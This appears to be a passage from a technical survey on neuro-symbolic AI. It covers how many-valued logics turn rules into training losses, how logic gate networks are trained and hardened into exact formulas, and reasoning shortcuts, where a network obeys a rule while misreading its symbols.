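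A continuous network can also be exact with more truth values, provided there is a smallest gap between them. If all truth values are multiples of 0.1, ReLU(1 − 10x) is exactly Gödel negation, and the larger of clip(1 − 10(x − y)) and y is exactly the Gödel implication. For multiples of 1/256, the slope has to be 256. Codes that pack infinitely many atoms into one number have no smallest gap between values, so T_P can be discontinuous even though every atom is either true or false.

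### Division without the jump

The product implication is useful despite its jump, because it can divide. *Neural networks as fuzzy logic formulas* uses this division in ŁΠ½, a logic that combines Łukasiewicz logic with product logic and adds the constant ½. The logic can construct all the other fractions between 0 and 1 from ½. For example, ½ times ½ is ¼, and the Łukasiewicz negation of ¼ is ¾. The product implication from ¾ to ¼ is ¼ divided by ¾, or ⅓.

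Unrestricted ŁΠ½ also contains the product implication from a variable p to 0. This is Gödel negation, which is 1 when p = 0 and 0 when p > 0, so no continuous network can compute it. Heiman and colleagues use versions of the logic that don't allow variables anywhere inside a product implication because, they say, product implication would make the logic more expressive than Rational Pavelka logic with multiplication. All formulas of that logic are continuous, so the jump at p = 0 is one example of the extra expressive power.

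With this restriction, both sides of every division are constants, so changing the inputs can't move a formula across the jump, and every formula is continuous. The restriction also rules out dividing one variable by another where this would be harmless, such as when both lie between ½ and 1. But a ReLU network couldn't compute that quotient exactly either, because y/x is curved. It can't multiply two variables exactly for the same reason, so the versions that match ReLU networks allow variables in at most one factor of a product.

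## What happens when a rule is used as a training signal?

The logics in the previous section give a rule a degree of truth, so a designer can make that degree part of the training loss. Gradient descent then changes the network's weights to raise it. Because gradient descent responds to the slopes of the connectives rather than their values, a network can break a rule badly and still learn nothing from it if the rule's truth value is flat at that point. A differentiable logic turns formulas into functions with usable gradients.

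### From a formula to a loss

In Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez introduced in 2016, each predicate is a network. The network for "chair" takes a list of numbers describing an object and outputs a truth value between 0 and 1. Many-valued connectives combine these values into one truth value for the whole formula. For a "for all" rule, the system calculates a truth value for each object in a batch of data and combines them, for example by multiplying. The loss is the negative of the rule's truth value.

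van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, work through the rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. Looking at a picture, a network gives 0.9 to "object 1 is a chair", 0.95 to "object 2 is part of object 1", 0.5 to "object 2 is a cushion" and 0.1 to "object 2 is an armrest". With the product as "and", x + y − xy as "or" and 1 − x + xy as "if", the rule's truth value for this pair is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.1) ≈ 0.62. A small increase in "cushion" raises this value by 0.77 times as much. The factor is 0.43 for "armrest", −0.43 for "chair" and −0.41 for "part of". The largest correction is therefore to raise "cushion", which is also what a person who knew the rule might suggest.

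DL2, which Marc Fischer and colleagues published in 2019, builds rules from comparisons between numbers. The comparison a ≤ b becomes the penalty max(0, a − b), "and" adds penalties, and "or" multiplies them. Suppose that the score for "shirt" must be at least as high as the scores for "boot" and "sandal", and the three scores are 2, 2.5 and 1. The penalties are 0.5 and 0, so the loss is 0.5. DL2 has no operation for "not", so negations must be moved into the comparisons, where "not (a ≤ b)" becomes "b < a". In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) set out DL2's definitions alongside those of its rivals and checked their properties with a proof assistant.

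Vehicle is a language for writing requirements for neural networks. It compiles the same requirement into a loss for training, using a differentiable logic that the user chooses, and into queries for a verifier, which tries to prove that the trained network meets the requirement. A typical requirement is robustness to changes of up to ε in each pixel of an image. This covers infinitely many images, too many to compute a penalty for each, so every training step first searches for the worst violation. The search starts near the original image, repeatedly changes the pixel values in the direction that raises the requirement's loss, and brings any value that has changed by more than ε back within that limit. Training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the image the search found.

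### One broken rule, four corrections

Suppose a network gives an object 0.9 for "raven" and 0.3 for "black", which conflicts with the rule "if raven, then black". *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) lists four possible responses. The object may be a black raven, so training should raise "black". It may be something else that isn't black, so training should lower "raven". Both outputs may be wrong. Or the object may be a rare white raven, in which case training should change nothing.

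The choice of implication determines which response the network learns. In the table, x is the value of "raven" and y is the value of "black". The slopes show how fast the rule's truth value changes as x or y increases. The last column shows the values x and y would reach if gradient ascent changed them directly, in tiny steps.

| Implication | Formula for x > y | Truth value | Slope in x | Slope in y | End point (x, y) |
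|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − x + y | 0.4 | −1 | 1 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Reichenbach | 1 − x + xy | 0.37 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 0.57, 1 |
| Gödel | y | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9, 0.9 |
| Goguen | y/x | 0.33 | −0.37 | 1.11 | 0.67, 0.67 |

The Goguen implication is the implication of product logic. The Reichenbach implication comes from reading "if x, then y" as "not x, or y" and computing "or" as x + y − xy.

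These implications give similar truth values but different corrections. The Łukasiewicz implication lowers "raven" and raises "black" at the same rate, whatever the evidence for each. The Gödel implication never lowers "raven". With the Reichenbach implication, the slope in y is x, so a higher value for "raven" gives a stronger push towards "black". The slope in x is −(1 − y), so a lower value for "black" gives a stronger push away from "raven".

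The differences grow when the network is fairly sure that the object is not a raven. For x = 0.1 and y = 0, the sensible correction is to lower x to 0. The Reichenbach slopes, −1 for x and 0.1 for y, mostly do this. The Gödel slopes are 0 and 1, and the Goguen slopes are 0 and 10, so both raise y, the value for "black", for an object that is probably neither black nor a raven.

When a rule's premise has truth value x = 0.499 and its conclusion has y = 0.5, the Łukasiewicz, Gödel and Goguen implications all equal 1 and have zero gradient, so the rule has no effect on the network even though the network is undecided about both statements. Any implication that is the residuum of a t-norm is flat in this way wherever x ≤ y, which covers half of all possible pairs of truth values. The Reichenbach implication still has nonzero slopes at this point, −0.5 in x and 0.499 in y.

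### Where the gradient disappears

If "and" is computed as the minimum, the gradient is nonzero only for the smallest value. With values of 0.9 and 0.3, for example, increasing the 0.9 doesn't change the result. A "for all" rule about a thousand images also takes the minimum, so the network learns only from the lowest-scoring image at each step. That image may well be a genuine exception, such as a white raven when the rule is that all ravens are black.

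Sending the gradient to only one variable at a time can also keep training from satisfying a formula. One example is "(a or b) and (not a or c)", with "and" computed as the minimum and "or" as the maximum, starting from a = 0.4, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1. The first half is 0.4 and the second is 0.6, so gradient ascent raises a. Once a passes 0.5, the second half becomes the smaller one, and gradient ascent lowers a again. Setting b and c to 1 would make the formula's truth value 1, but they never receive a gradient, so the value stays around 0.5. In van Krieken and colleagues' simulations, gradient ascent fully satisfied this formula from 88.8% of random starting points.

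The Łukasiewicz "and" has a slope of 1 for both inputs when x + y is above 1 and a slope of 0 when it is below. With n inputs, none gets a gradient unless their average exceeds (n − 1)/n. This holds for only 1/n! of all possible inputs, or about one in 3.6 million for n = 10, so a "for all" rule that joins many cases with this "and" is flat for almost all inputs.

The product has a slope for every input, equal to the product of all the other inputs. If two statements each have the value 0.1, both need correcting, but their slopes are only 0.1. Taking the logarithm solves this because log(xy) = log x + log y, so the slope in x becomes 1/x, which is largest for the smallest values. Maximizing this logarithm is the same as minimizing cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, with "true" as the correct label for each statement.

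### Tests on handwritten digits

Van Krieken and colleagues tested these operators on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. They kept the labels of 1% of the images and used the other 99% only through rules. One part of the network named the digit in an image, and another judged whether two images showed the same digit. The rules were:

- If x is a zero and y is a zero, then x and y are the same digit.
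- If x is a zero and x and y are the same digit, then y is a zero.
- If x and y are the same digit, then y and x are the same digit.

The first two rules had a version for each of the ten digits. The network classified 95.2% of the test digits correctly when trained on the labelled images alone, with a spread of 0.2 percentage points between runs.

The next table compares implication operators, with all other operators held fixed. It shows what share of the total gradient raised conclusions rather than lowered premises, and how often each kind of change was in the right direction.

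| Implication | Accuracy | Share raising conclusions | Conclusions raised correctly | Premises lowered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 96.3% | 9% | 73% | 98% |
| Łukasiewicz | 96.0% | 50% | 7% | 93% |
| max(1 − x, y) | 95.7% | 8% | 82% | 98% |
| Goguen | 93.6% | 99% | 0% | 87% |
| Gödel | 90.5% | 100% | 5% | – |

The two implications that almost only raised conclusions made the network worse than it was without rules. Lowering premises was more reliable, as the 98% in the last column shows, but this is partly due to chance. Two random images are both zeros about one time in a hundred, so lowering "x is a zero and y is a zero" is almost always right, while raising "y is a zero" is right only one time in ten. The Gödel implication has the same slopes as the Łukasiewicz implication, except that its slope for the premise is always 0, and its accuracy was 5.5 points lower.

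Results also depended heavily on how operators were combined. On a second task, with rules about pairs of digits that add up to 9, one combination that used the product as "and" with its matching "or" gave 20.3% accuracy. When every operator came from the product, accuracy was 96.1%. Among the other combinations built from a single t-norm, only one clearly beat training on the labelled images alone. It used a Yager t-norm, one of a range between Łukasiewicz's and the minimum, and reached 95.5%.

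The best combinations mixed operators from different families. They used the logarithm of the product for "for all", a generalised mean for "there is", a Yager t-norm for "and", and an S-shaped version of the Reichenbach implication. With the rules of both tasks, they reached 98.0%. Ladder Networks, a method without logic, had already reached 98.9% with only 100 labelled images.

When operators from different families are mixed, formulas that are equivalent in ordinary logic no longer have the same value. With the best operators, "if raven, then black" has the value 0.23 for the raven example, while "not raven, or black" has 0.34. The two formulas also have different slopes, so the wording of a rule affects what the network learns. Van Krieken and colleagues leave open whether good logical behaviour or good test results should decide the choice of operators.

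### No "and" has every desirable property

Part of this conflict is unavoidable. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020) studies robots that learn from rewards. Signal temporal logic (STL) describes what a robot should do over time, and its usual reward for "A and B" is the smaller of the rewards for A and B. Progress on the other requirement therefore doesn't change the reward, which Varnai and Dimarogonas call the shadowing problem. They wanted an "and" with what they call the shadow-lifting property, meaning that when all the conjuncts have the same value, raising any one of them raises the result.

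No such "and" can also be both idempotent ("A and A" equals A) and associative (grouping makes no difference). Comparing the ratings (1, 1, 1 + ε) with (1, 1 + ε, 1 + ε), where ε is a small positive number, shows this.

1. In the first set, combine the two 1s. By idempotence the result is 1, which leaves 1 and 1 + ε.
2. In the second set, combine the two copies of 1 + ε. The result is 1 + ε, which again leaves 1 and 1 + ε.
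3. By associativity, the grouping doesn't matter, so both sets must have the same overall rating.
4. The sets differ only in the middle rating, which is higher in the second. By shadow-lifting, the slope for the middle rating is positive at (1, 1, 1), so for small ε the second set must rate higher. This contradicts step 3.

Every differentiable logic therefore has to give up at least one of the three properties.

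| "And" | Idempotent | Associative | Shadow-lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | yes | yes | no |
| Average | yes | no | yes |
| Product, or DL2's sum of penalties | no | yes | yes |
| Varnai and Dimarogonas's version for STL | yes | no | yes |

Varnai and Dimarogonas gave up associativity, so they had to define a separate operation for each number of conjuncts. They also proved that an idempotent "and" can't be smooth everywhere if the sign of its result must show whether the conjunction is true. When one requirement's rating is 0 and the other's is positive, the result must be 0, however large the positive rating is, so both slopes at (0, 0) are 0. But idempotence requires the result to rise from 0 to ε when both ratings do, which is impossible for a smooth function whose slopes there are both 0.

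### Why "zero loss means the rule holds" is not enough

Fischer and colleagues proved that a DL2 loss is 0 exactly when the network satisfies the formula. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026), Capucci, Atkey and colleagues object that such a theorem is of little use because in practice the loss never reaches exactly 0. The theorem also doesn't explain why lowering the loss from 2 to 1 should bring a network closer to satisfying the rule.

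A loss that is 0 when the rule holds and 1 when it doesn't would satisfy the same theorem, although it has no gradient. DL2's positive loss values are also hard to interpret. Its loss for "A or A" is the square of its loss for A, so a loss of 10 becomes 100, while a loss of 0.1 becomes 0.01.

### Quantitative linear logic

Capucci and colleagues propose an alternative, quantitative linear logic (QLL), which builds on the linear logic that Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Linear logic treats statements as resources, so having a statement twice differs from having it once. This suits losses, because adding the same penalty twice doubles its contribution.

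In the version for training, values run from −∞ to +∞, and lower values are more true. The comparison a ≤ b becomes a − b, without DL2's cut-off at 0, so a network that satisfies a requirement by a wide margin has a lower loss than one that barely does. "Not a" is −a. The ordinary "and" and "or" are

- a and b: (1/p) · log(eᵖᵃ + eᵖᵇ)
- a or b: −(1/p) · log(e⁻ᵖᵃ + e⁻ᵖᵇ)

where p is a positive number called the hardness. As p grows, "and" approaches the maximum and "or" the minimum. (The roles are reversed because higher values are less true.) Linear logic also has a second "and", which here is simply a + b.

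Suppose a network violates one requirement by 1 and satisfies another with a margin of 1, so the values are 1 and −1. With p = 1, their conjunction is 1.13, and the slopes are 0.88 for the violated requirement and 0.12 for the satisfied one. The slopes always add up to 1 and are never 0, but they can become very small. With p = 5, the satisfied requirement has a slope of 0.00005.

Capucci and colleagues also built a system of formal proofs for the logic, in which each proof has a numerical strength. The provability of a statement is the strength of its best proof. They proved that

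- removing intermediate lemmas from a proof never has to weaken it, which logicians regard as a basic test of a proof system;
- a contradiction has provability 0;
- provability approaches that of a version of ordinary linear logic as p grows; and
- for a network's outputs on a given input, the provability of a formula equals e⁻ˡᵒˢˢ.

By the last result, a loss of 0 corresponds to a provability of 1, and lowering the loss by 0.7 roughly doubles the provability. Every value of the loss therefore has a logical meaning, and lowering the loss always satisfies the formula better in this numerical sense.

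QLL gives up idempotence, so the loss for "A and A" is higher than the loss for A by (log 2)/p, or about 0.14 for p = 5. If two requirements then both hold with a margin of 0.1, their conjunction has a loss of 0.04, which looks like a violation. If both fail by 0.1, their disjunction has a loss of −0.04, which looks like success. The sign of the loss is a reliable test of ordinary truth only in the limit of large p, where "and" and "or" are exactly maximum and minimum.

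The logic also loses the distributive law, which maximum and minimum obey, so two classically equivalent ways of writing a rule can still have different values. If A, B and C all have the value 0 and p is 1, "A and (B or C)" is 0.41, while "(A and B) or (A and C)" is 0.

The equation between loss and provability applies only to provability in QLL, and doesn't establish how low the training loss must be for the original yes-or-no rule to hold. It also covers one input at a time, so the search for violations has to handle the "for all" over infinitely many images.

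### Do the new losses work better?

In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) compared QLL with DL2, STL and several many-valued logics. They trained small image classifiers with each loss, then gave a verifier 30 seconds per test image to prove that the rule held for every image within ε of it. The table shows the share of test images for which the verifier succeeded, averaged over five runs.

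| Rule and data | No rule | DL2 | STL | QLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct digit's score exceeds a fixed threshold (MNIST) | 2.0% | 24.2% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| The correct digit has the highest score (MNIST) | 0.0% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 46.0% |
| Clothing scores above all footwear, and vice versa (Fashion-MNIST) | 19.0% | 31.0% | 25.8% | 87.2% |
| Exactly one of each pair of opposite faces is visible (dice) | 6.2% | 3.2% | 10.6% | 14.7% |

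The first rule is a single comparison without "and" or "or", so STL and QLL treat it identically. DL2 differs from them only in that its loss is flat once the rule holds. The 69-point gap therefore can't come from the connectives, and Flinkow and colleagues attribute it largely to the missing gradient. The second rule joins several comparisons with "and", and there the connective matters, since STL falls to zero and QLL doesn't.

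Ordinary tests can be misleading when a network is trained with a many-valued logic. For the second rule, a search found no violations on 94.7% of the images when the network had been trained with Gödel logic, but the verifier found violations for almost all the images it checked. A search that follows the slope of the loss has no direction to follow where the loss is flat, so its failure to find violations is weak evidence that the network obeys the rule.

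QLL's advantage has caveats. Accuracy was 0.1 to 2.2 points lower than without rules. Results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 23 points for QLL on the second rule. On the dice, even QLL left most images unverified. Flinkow and colleagues, two of whom helped to develop the theory, call their experiments purely demonstrative. They haven't proved any bound that connects a low loss with satisfaction of the original rule, so they can't fully explain why QLL does better.

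### Losses based on probability

Probabilistic losses avoid the problem of wording. Semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, reads the network's outputs as probabilities of independent statements. It adds up the probabilities of all interpretations in which the rule is true and takes minus the logarithm of the total. For the raven example, these are

- raven and black: 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27
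- not raven, but black: 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03
- neither: 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07

The total is 0.37, so the loss is about 0.99. Equivalent formulas are true in the same interpretations, so they always have the same loss. "Raven or raven" has probability 0.9, the same as "raven", whereas computing it as x + y − xy would give 0.99.

DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues published in the same year, extends this idea to logic programs. A network supplies probabilities for basic facts, such as which digit an image shows, and the program calculates the probability of a conclusion. To find the probability that two digits sum to 9, the program adds the probabilities of the ten possible pairs, from 0 and 9 to 9 and 0. Training can then adjust the network using the gradient of this total.

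A formula with n atoms has 2ⁿ interpretations, and no known method can always quickly add up the probabilities of those that satisfy the formula. Both systems therefore first compile the formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications that counts no interpretation twice. The circuit gives the exact probability and its gradient at every training step, but it can be exponentially larger than the formula. By comparison, evaluating the formula in a many-valued logic takes only one operation per connective.

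Probabilistic losses also don't determine which correction is right. The raven rule's probability, 0.37, equals its Reichenbach truth value, and their slopes are the same before taking the logarithm. Van Krieken and colleagues therefore expect semantic loss to share many of the practical problems they found, including the imbalance between premises and conclusions.

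## Can a network be trained so that it ends as exact logic?

A network trained with rules in its loss is still an ordinary network and may break those rules. Another approach is to build the network from logical operations and use training to select which ones. The finished network is then a logical formula.

Gradient descent can't train a network of hard logic gates directly, because hard gates, like step functions, have a slope of zero almost everywhere. The choice of gate is also discrete, so no small step leads from "and" to "or". Researchers therefore train a soft version of the network and convert it to hard logic at the end. They call the resulting change in performance the discretization gap.

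### Learning which gate to use

Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, built networks in which every node has two inputs. Two inputs of 0 or 1 have four combinations, and a gate outputs 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. They include "and", "or", XOR, copying one input and always giving 0. The method works as follows:

1. Turn the input into zeros and ones, for example by comparing each pixel's brightness with a threshold.
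2. Connect the nodes at random. These connections never change.
3. Replace every gate with a soft version that accepts any numbers from 0 to 1. "a and b" becomes ab, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab.
4. Give every node 16 trainable weights, one per gate, and turn them into probabilities with the formula pᵢ = e^(wᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ). The node outputs the average of the 16 soft gates, weighted by these probabilities.
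5. Divide the last layer into one group of nodes per class and add up the outputs in each group. The class with the highest total is the network's answer.
6. After training, keep only the likeliest gate at each node.

The finished network has no weights, and each gate can be stored in 4 bits. Later versions, such as the one in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), also learn the connections and the input thresholds.

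### A node that changes when it hardens

Suppose that after training, a node has probabilities of 0.4 for "and", 0.35 for "or" and 0.25 for XOR.

| a | b | and | or | XOR | Soft node | Hardened node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |

The soft node's output is above 0.5 whenever at least one input is 1, so it behaves like "or". But "and" is the most likely single gate, so hardening turns the node into "and".

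Further training can resolve this. The slope of the node's output with respect to a gate's weight is the gate's probability times the gate's output minus the node's output. For a = 1 and b = 0, the slopes are −0.24 for "and", 0.14 for "or" and 0.10 for XOR, so if the output should be higher, gradient descent reduces the probability of "and". In most nodes, one gate eventually gets nearly all the probability, and hardening then changes little. Petersen and colleagues found a gap in accuracy of less than 0.1 percentage points on the MNIST digits.

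Soft inputs can also cause a gap. If a and b are both 0.6, a node that has settled on "and" outputs 0.36, but rounding the inputs first would give 1.

### Gumbel noise and the straight-through estimator

The gap is larger for deep networks on harder tasks, such as sorting the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) reduced the gap by using hard gates during training as well.

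At every training step, each node adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each gate's probability and uses the gate with the highest total. These random numbers, called Gumbel noise, have the form −log(−log u), where u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They make the node pick each gate with exactly that gate's probability. In the example, the logarithms are −0.92, −1.05 and −1.39. If the noise is 0.2, 0.9 and −0.3, the totals are −0.72, −0.15 and −1.69, so the node acts as "or" in this step.

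Picking a single gate gives no usable gradient, so Yousefi and colleagues use a straight-through estimator. The network computes its output with the hard gates but computes the gradients as if each node had output the soft mixture. These are not the hard network's true gradients, but they work well enough in practice. Because the output never comes from a mixture, a node can reliably lower the loss only by settling on one gate.

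They compared this with Petersen and colleagues' original method on CIFAR-10, using networks with 12 layers of 256,000 nodes. The new method reached the original's best accuracy 4.5 times faster and reduced the discretization gap by 98%. After training with the original method, 49.8% of the nodes were still about as undecided as before, compared with none under the new method. Noise without hard gates also narrowed the gap, but by less.

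On MNIST, the original method's gap was only 0.17 percentage points, so there was little to improve. A smaller gap doesn't make a network accurate. In Yousefi and colleagues' tests of different noise settings, the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.8%. Petersen and colleagues' largest network, which had more gates, reached 62.1%.

To explain the smaller gap, Yousefi and colleagues prove that noise approximately adds a penalty for sharp curvature in the loss. Training then favours flat regions, where hardening the gates should do less damage. The approximation is accurate only for weak noise, but they also apply it to strong noise.

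### The likeliest gates can make a bad network

A discretization gap of zero means only that the hard network performs as well as the soft one. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, proved that a much better hard network may exist than the one discretization produces, even if the soft network is perfect and every node has almost all its probability on one gate.

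In a simple case of the proof, a network adds up the outputs of 100 nodes, and the correct total is always 1. Each node has a 99% probability of being the gate "always 0" and a 1% probability of being "always 1". The soft total is 100 × 0.01 = 1, which is correct. Hardening turns every node into "always 0", so the total becomes 0. A hard network with exactly one "always 1" gate would have been correct. With 10,000 nodes, each could be 99.99% certain and the error would be just as large.

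This network is artificial, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to choose better gates in real ones. Gerlach tried to use the slope of the loss to predict how the loss would change if a given gate replaced a node. The predictions were good for the most likely gate, which usually changes the node's output very little, but poor for the gates predicted to give the lowest loss. Those gates often change the output a lot, and the slope is a reliable guide only for small changes.

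Fixing the gates before the end of training improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10, one type of network reached 64.6% when Gerlach fixed them after training, and 66.4% when he fixed them all after 400,000 of the 600,000 training steps. It reached 66.3% when he fixed each gate separately, once the slopes suggested that this would do no harm.

### What logic gates give up

On simple images, networks of logic gates are about as accurate as ordinary neural networks. Petersen and colleagues' MNIST network classified 98.47% of test images correctly with 384,000 gates, while an ordinary network with 22.6 million parameters reached 98.40%. A smaller version with 97.7% accuracy classified more than a million images per second on one processor core. In *Silicon Aware Neural Networks*, Fieldhouse and Tang (2026) translated such a network gate by gate into a chip design. In simulation, the chip classified 41.8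 million digits per second with about 97% accuracy.

The loss of accuracy is larger for photographs. On CIFAR-10, Petersen and colleagues reached 62.1%, while ordinary fully connected networks reached up to 74.3%. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2024) reached 86.3% with 61 million gates by applying the same small trees of gates across the whole image. Much smaller networks in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks* (2026) reached 72.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on MNIST.

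Adding gates brings diminishing returns. In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that the trees of gates became more alike in wider networks. Letting the network select between groups of gates for each image raised accuracy from 68.6% to 70.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 10.6% to 13.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They say that logic gate networks still lag behind standard image classifiers and remain difficult to scale to the size of a large language model.

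Extra layers help even less. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) reports that making randomly wired networks deeper brings little benefit and eventually lowers accuracy. One reason is that the 16 gates form eight pairs of opposites, such as "and" and "not and". If all gates are equally likely, the opposites cancel and the node outputs 0.5 whatever its inputs. At the start of training, a signal therefore fades with every layer.

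Rüttgers, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, blame the 16 weights for both the fading gradients and the discretization errors, and replace these weights with four numbers, one for each row of the gate's truth table. In the earlier example, the four numbers would be 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.75, and rounding them gives "or", which matches the soft node's behaviour.

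A hardened network is an exact formula of ordinary logic, whatever its accuracy. But a formula with hundreds of thousands of randomly connected gates is no easier to read than a table of weights.

### Pushing weights to whole numbers

Łukasiewicz neural networks are meant to produce formulas that people can read. ReLU networks with integer weights compute the truth functions of Łukasiewicz logic, known as McNaughton functions, so one can train an ordinary network while pushing its weights towards integers.

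*Symbolic Knowledge Extraction Using Łukasiewicz Logics* (Leandro, 2016) uses neurons with weights of −1, 0 or 1, an integer bias, and outputs clipped to the range from 0 to 1. A neuron with p positive and n negative weights computes the "and" of its inputs if its bias is 1 − p, and their "or" if its bias is n. In both cases, a negative weight negates the input. For example, clip(x + y − z − 1) is x ⊙ y ⊙ ¬z.

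Other neurons, such as clip(y + z − x), fit neither pattern. Leandro calls them unrepresentable and replaces them with the closest formula of a simple form. For this neuron, one candidate is ¬x ⊙ (y ⊕ z), which matches it on seven of the eight combinations of zeros and ones. But the identity that produced a formula for clip(2x − y) also gives the exact formula ((z ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ y) ⊙ (z ⊕ ¬x).

In September 2026, Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, compared three ways to reach integer weights:

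- **Levenberg–Marquardt** is a fast training method for small networks that uses information about the curvature of the loss. Towards the end, a smooth function pulls the weights closer to integers.
- **Straight-through estimation** computes the output with weights rounded to −1, 0 or 1, but applies the gradients to an unrounded copy.
- **Penalties** add |w| and w²(1 − w²) to the loss for every weight w. The second term is zero at −1, 0 and 1. As written, however, it pushes weights near 1 past 1, so a final step has to cut them back.

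The first test was to recover known formulas from their truth tables. Levenberg–Marquardt recovered x₁ ⊙ (x₃ → x₆) exactly in one of ten trials, and (x₄ → x₆) ⊙ (x₆ → x₂) in five of ten. The other two methods always produced integer weights, but the resulting networks fitted the tables poorly on average. In all ten trials on the second formula, the penalty method produced a network that always output 0.

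Leandro then used six standard datasets. Three of them are the MONK problems, whose answers follow from short rules about six attributes. Petersen and colleagues had tested their logic gates on the same problems. The last column gives the best average among Leandro's three methods.

| Problem | Ordinary network | Logic gates | Łukasiewicz network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONK-1 | 100% | 100% | 60.0% |
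| MONK-2 | 100% | 90.9% | 70.4% |
| MONK-3 | 93.5% | 97.7% | 71.4% |

The penalty method gave the same answer for every input on five of the six datasets. On MONK-2, it always gave the more common answer, which scores 67.1%. Levenberg–Marquardt reached integer weights in all ten trials on MONK-3, but in only six on a mushroom dataset and none on a breast cancer dataset.

Only one trial, on MONK-3, produced a formula that needed no approximation. After six steps, Levenberg–Marquardt training arrived at ¬(body_shape ⊕ jacket_colour), which classified 97.2% of the test cases correctly. Leandro attributes the remaining errors to wrong labels in the data. But a decision-tree program in Petersen and colleagues' comparison scored 100% on this problem, so the formula is probably incomplete. It also leaves out the values of body shape and jacket colour, although each attribute has several.

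Leandro also presents a five-variable formula for heart disease, found with the penalty method, that has an accuracy of 85.0%. But in his results table, the method's accuracy is exactly 60.0% in every trial on the same data. The 85.0% can't come from those trials, so it is weak evidence that the approach works on medical data.

### Keeping every neuron a valid connective

IBM's Logical Neural Networks start from formulas that someone supplies, with one neuron for each connective. Training can change how much each input matters, but it must not turn an "and" into something else. Riegel and colleagues define a weighted "and" as

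clip(β − w₁(1 − x₁) − … − wₙ(1 − xₙ)),

where β is a bias and no weight is negative. With β and all the weights equal to 1, this is the Łukasiewicz ⊙. They also choose a threshold α above ½. Values of at least α count as true, and values of at most 1 − α count as false.

For the neuron to remain an "and", its output must be true when all its inputs are true, and false when any input is false. The worst cases give two conditions:

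- β − (1 − α)(w₁ + … + wₙ) ≥ α
- β − αwᵢ ≤ 1 − α, for every input i

With α = 0.9, β = 1.5 and weights of 2 and 3, both conditions hold. If the first input is 0.6 and the second is 1, the output is 0.7. Swapping the inputs gives 0.3, because the second input has a larger weight. The second condition prevents training from lowering the first weight to 0.5. With that weight, inputs of 0.1 and 1 would give an output of 1, so "x₁ and x₂" would count as true although x₁ is false.

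Both conditions can hold only if α is greater than n/(n + 1), so an "and" with ten inputs needs a threshold above 0.91. C-IL²P, the 1999 system for encoding rules, has the same limit on a scale from −1 to 1.

Each neuron stores a lower and an upper bound on its truth value. Bounds of 0 and 1 mean nothing is known, and a lower bound above the upper one indicates a contradiction. The network can also use the bounds on a formula to calculate bounds on its parts. In Łukasiewicz logic, if x → y is at least 0.9 and y is at most 0.2, then x is at most 0.3. Bounds can only tighten, so the calculation can't alternate between values forever, as it does in some early rule networks.

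This approach keeps the meaning of each neuron, but it needs suitable formulas to start with. Variables also limit its scale, because a neuron has to store bounds for each combination of objects it considers. A formula with three variables and 1,000 objects can have a billion combinations.

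## Do the network's symbols keep their intended meaning?

A network can satisfy a rule perfectly while its symbols mean the wrong things. Suppose it sees images of two handwritten bits, a and b, and has to predict y, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The designer supplies the rule y = a XOR b. The training data give the correct y for each image, but not a and b. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 never makes a mistake:

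| Image shows | Network reads | XOR of the reading | Correct y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rule restricts how a, b and y relate, but it doesn't specify what a 0 looks like. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the table already covers every case.

### Counting reasoning shortcuts

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey that the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published in July 2026, call this a reasoning shortcut. They consider systems in which a network reads concepts from an input, such as the two bits, and rules then derive a label, here y. A reasoning shortcut occurs when the system predicts labels accurately and obeys the rules but reads the concepts incorrectly. ("Symbol grounding" means connecting symbols to what they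 stand for, and is unrelated to the grounding of rules with variables.)

One of their examples is a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Either one is enough to require a stop, so a car whose network reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian still stops every time.

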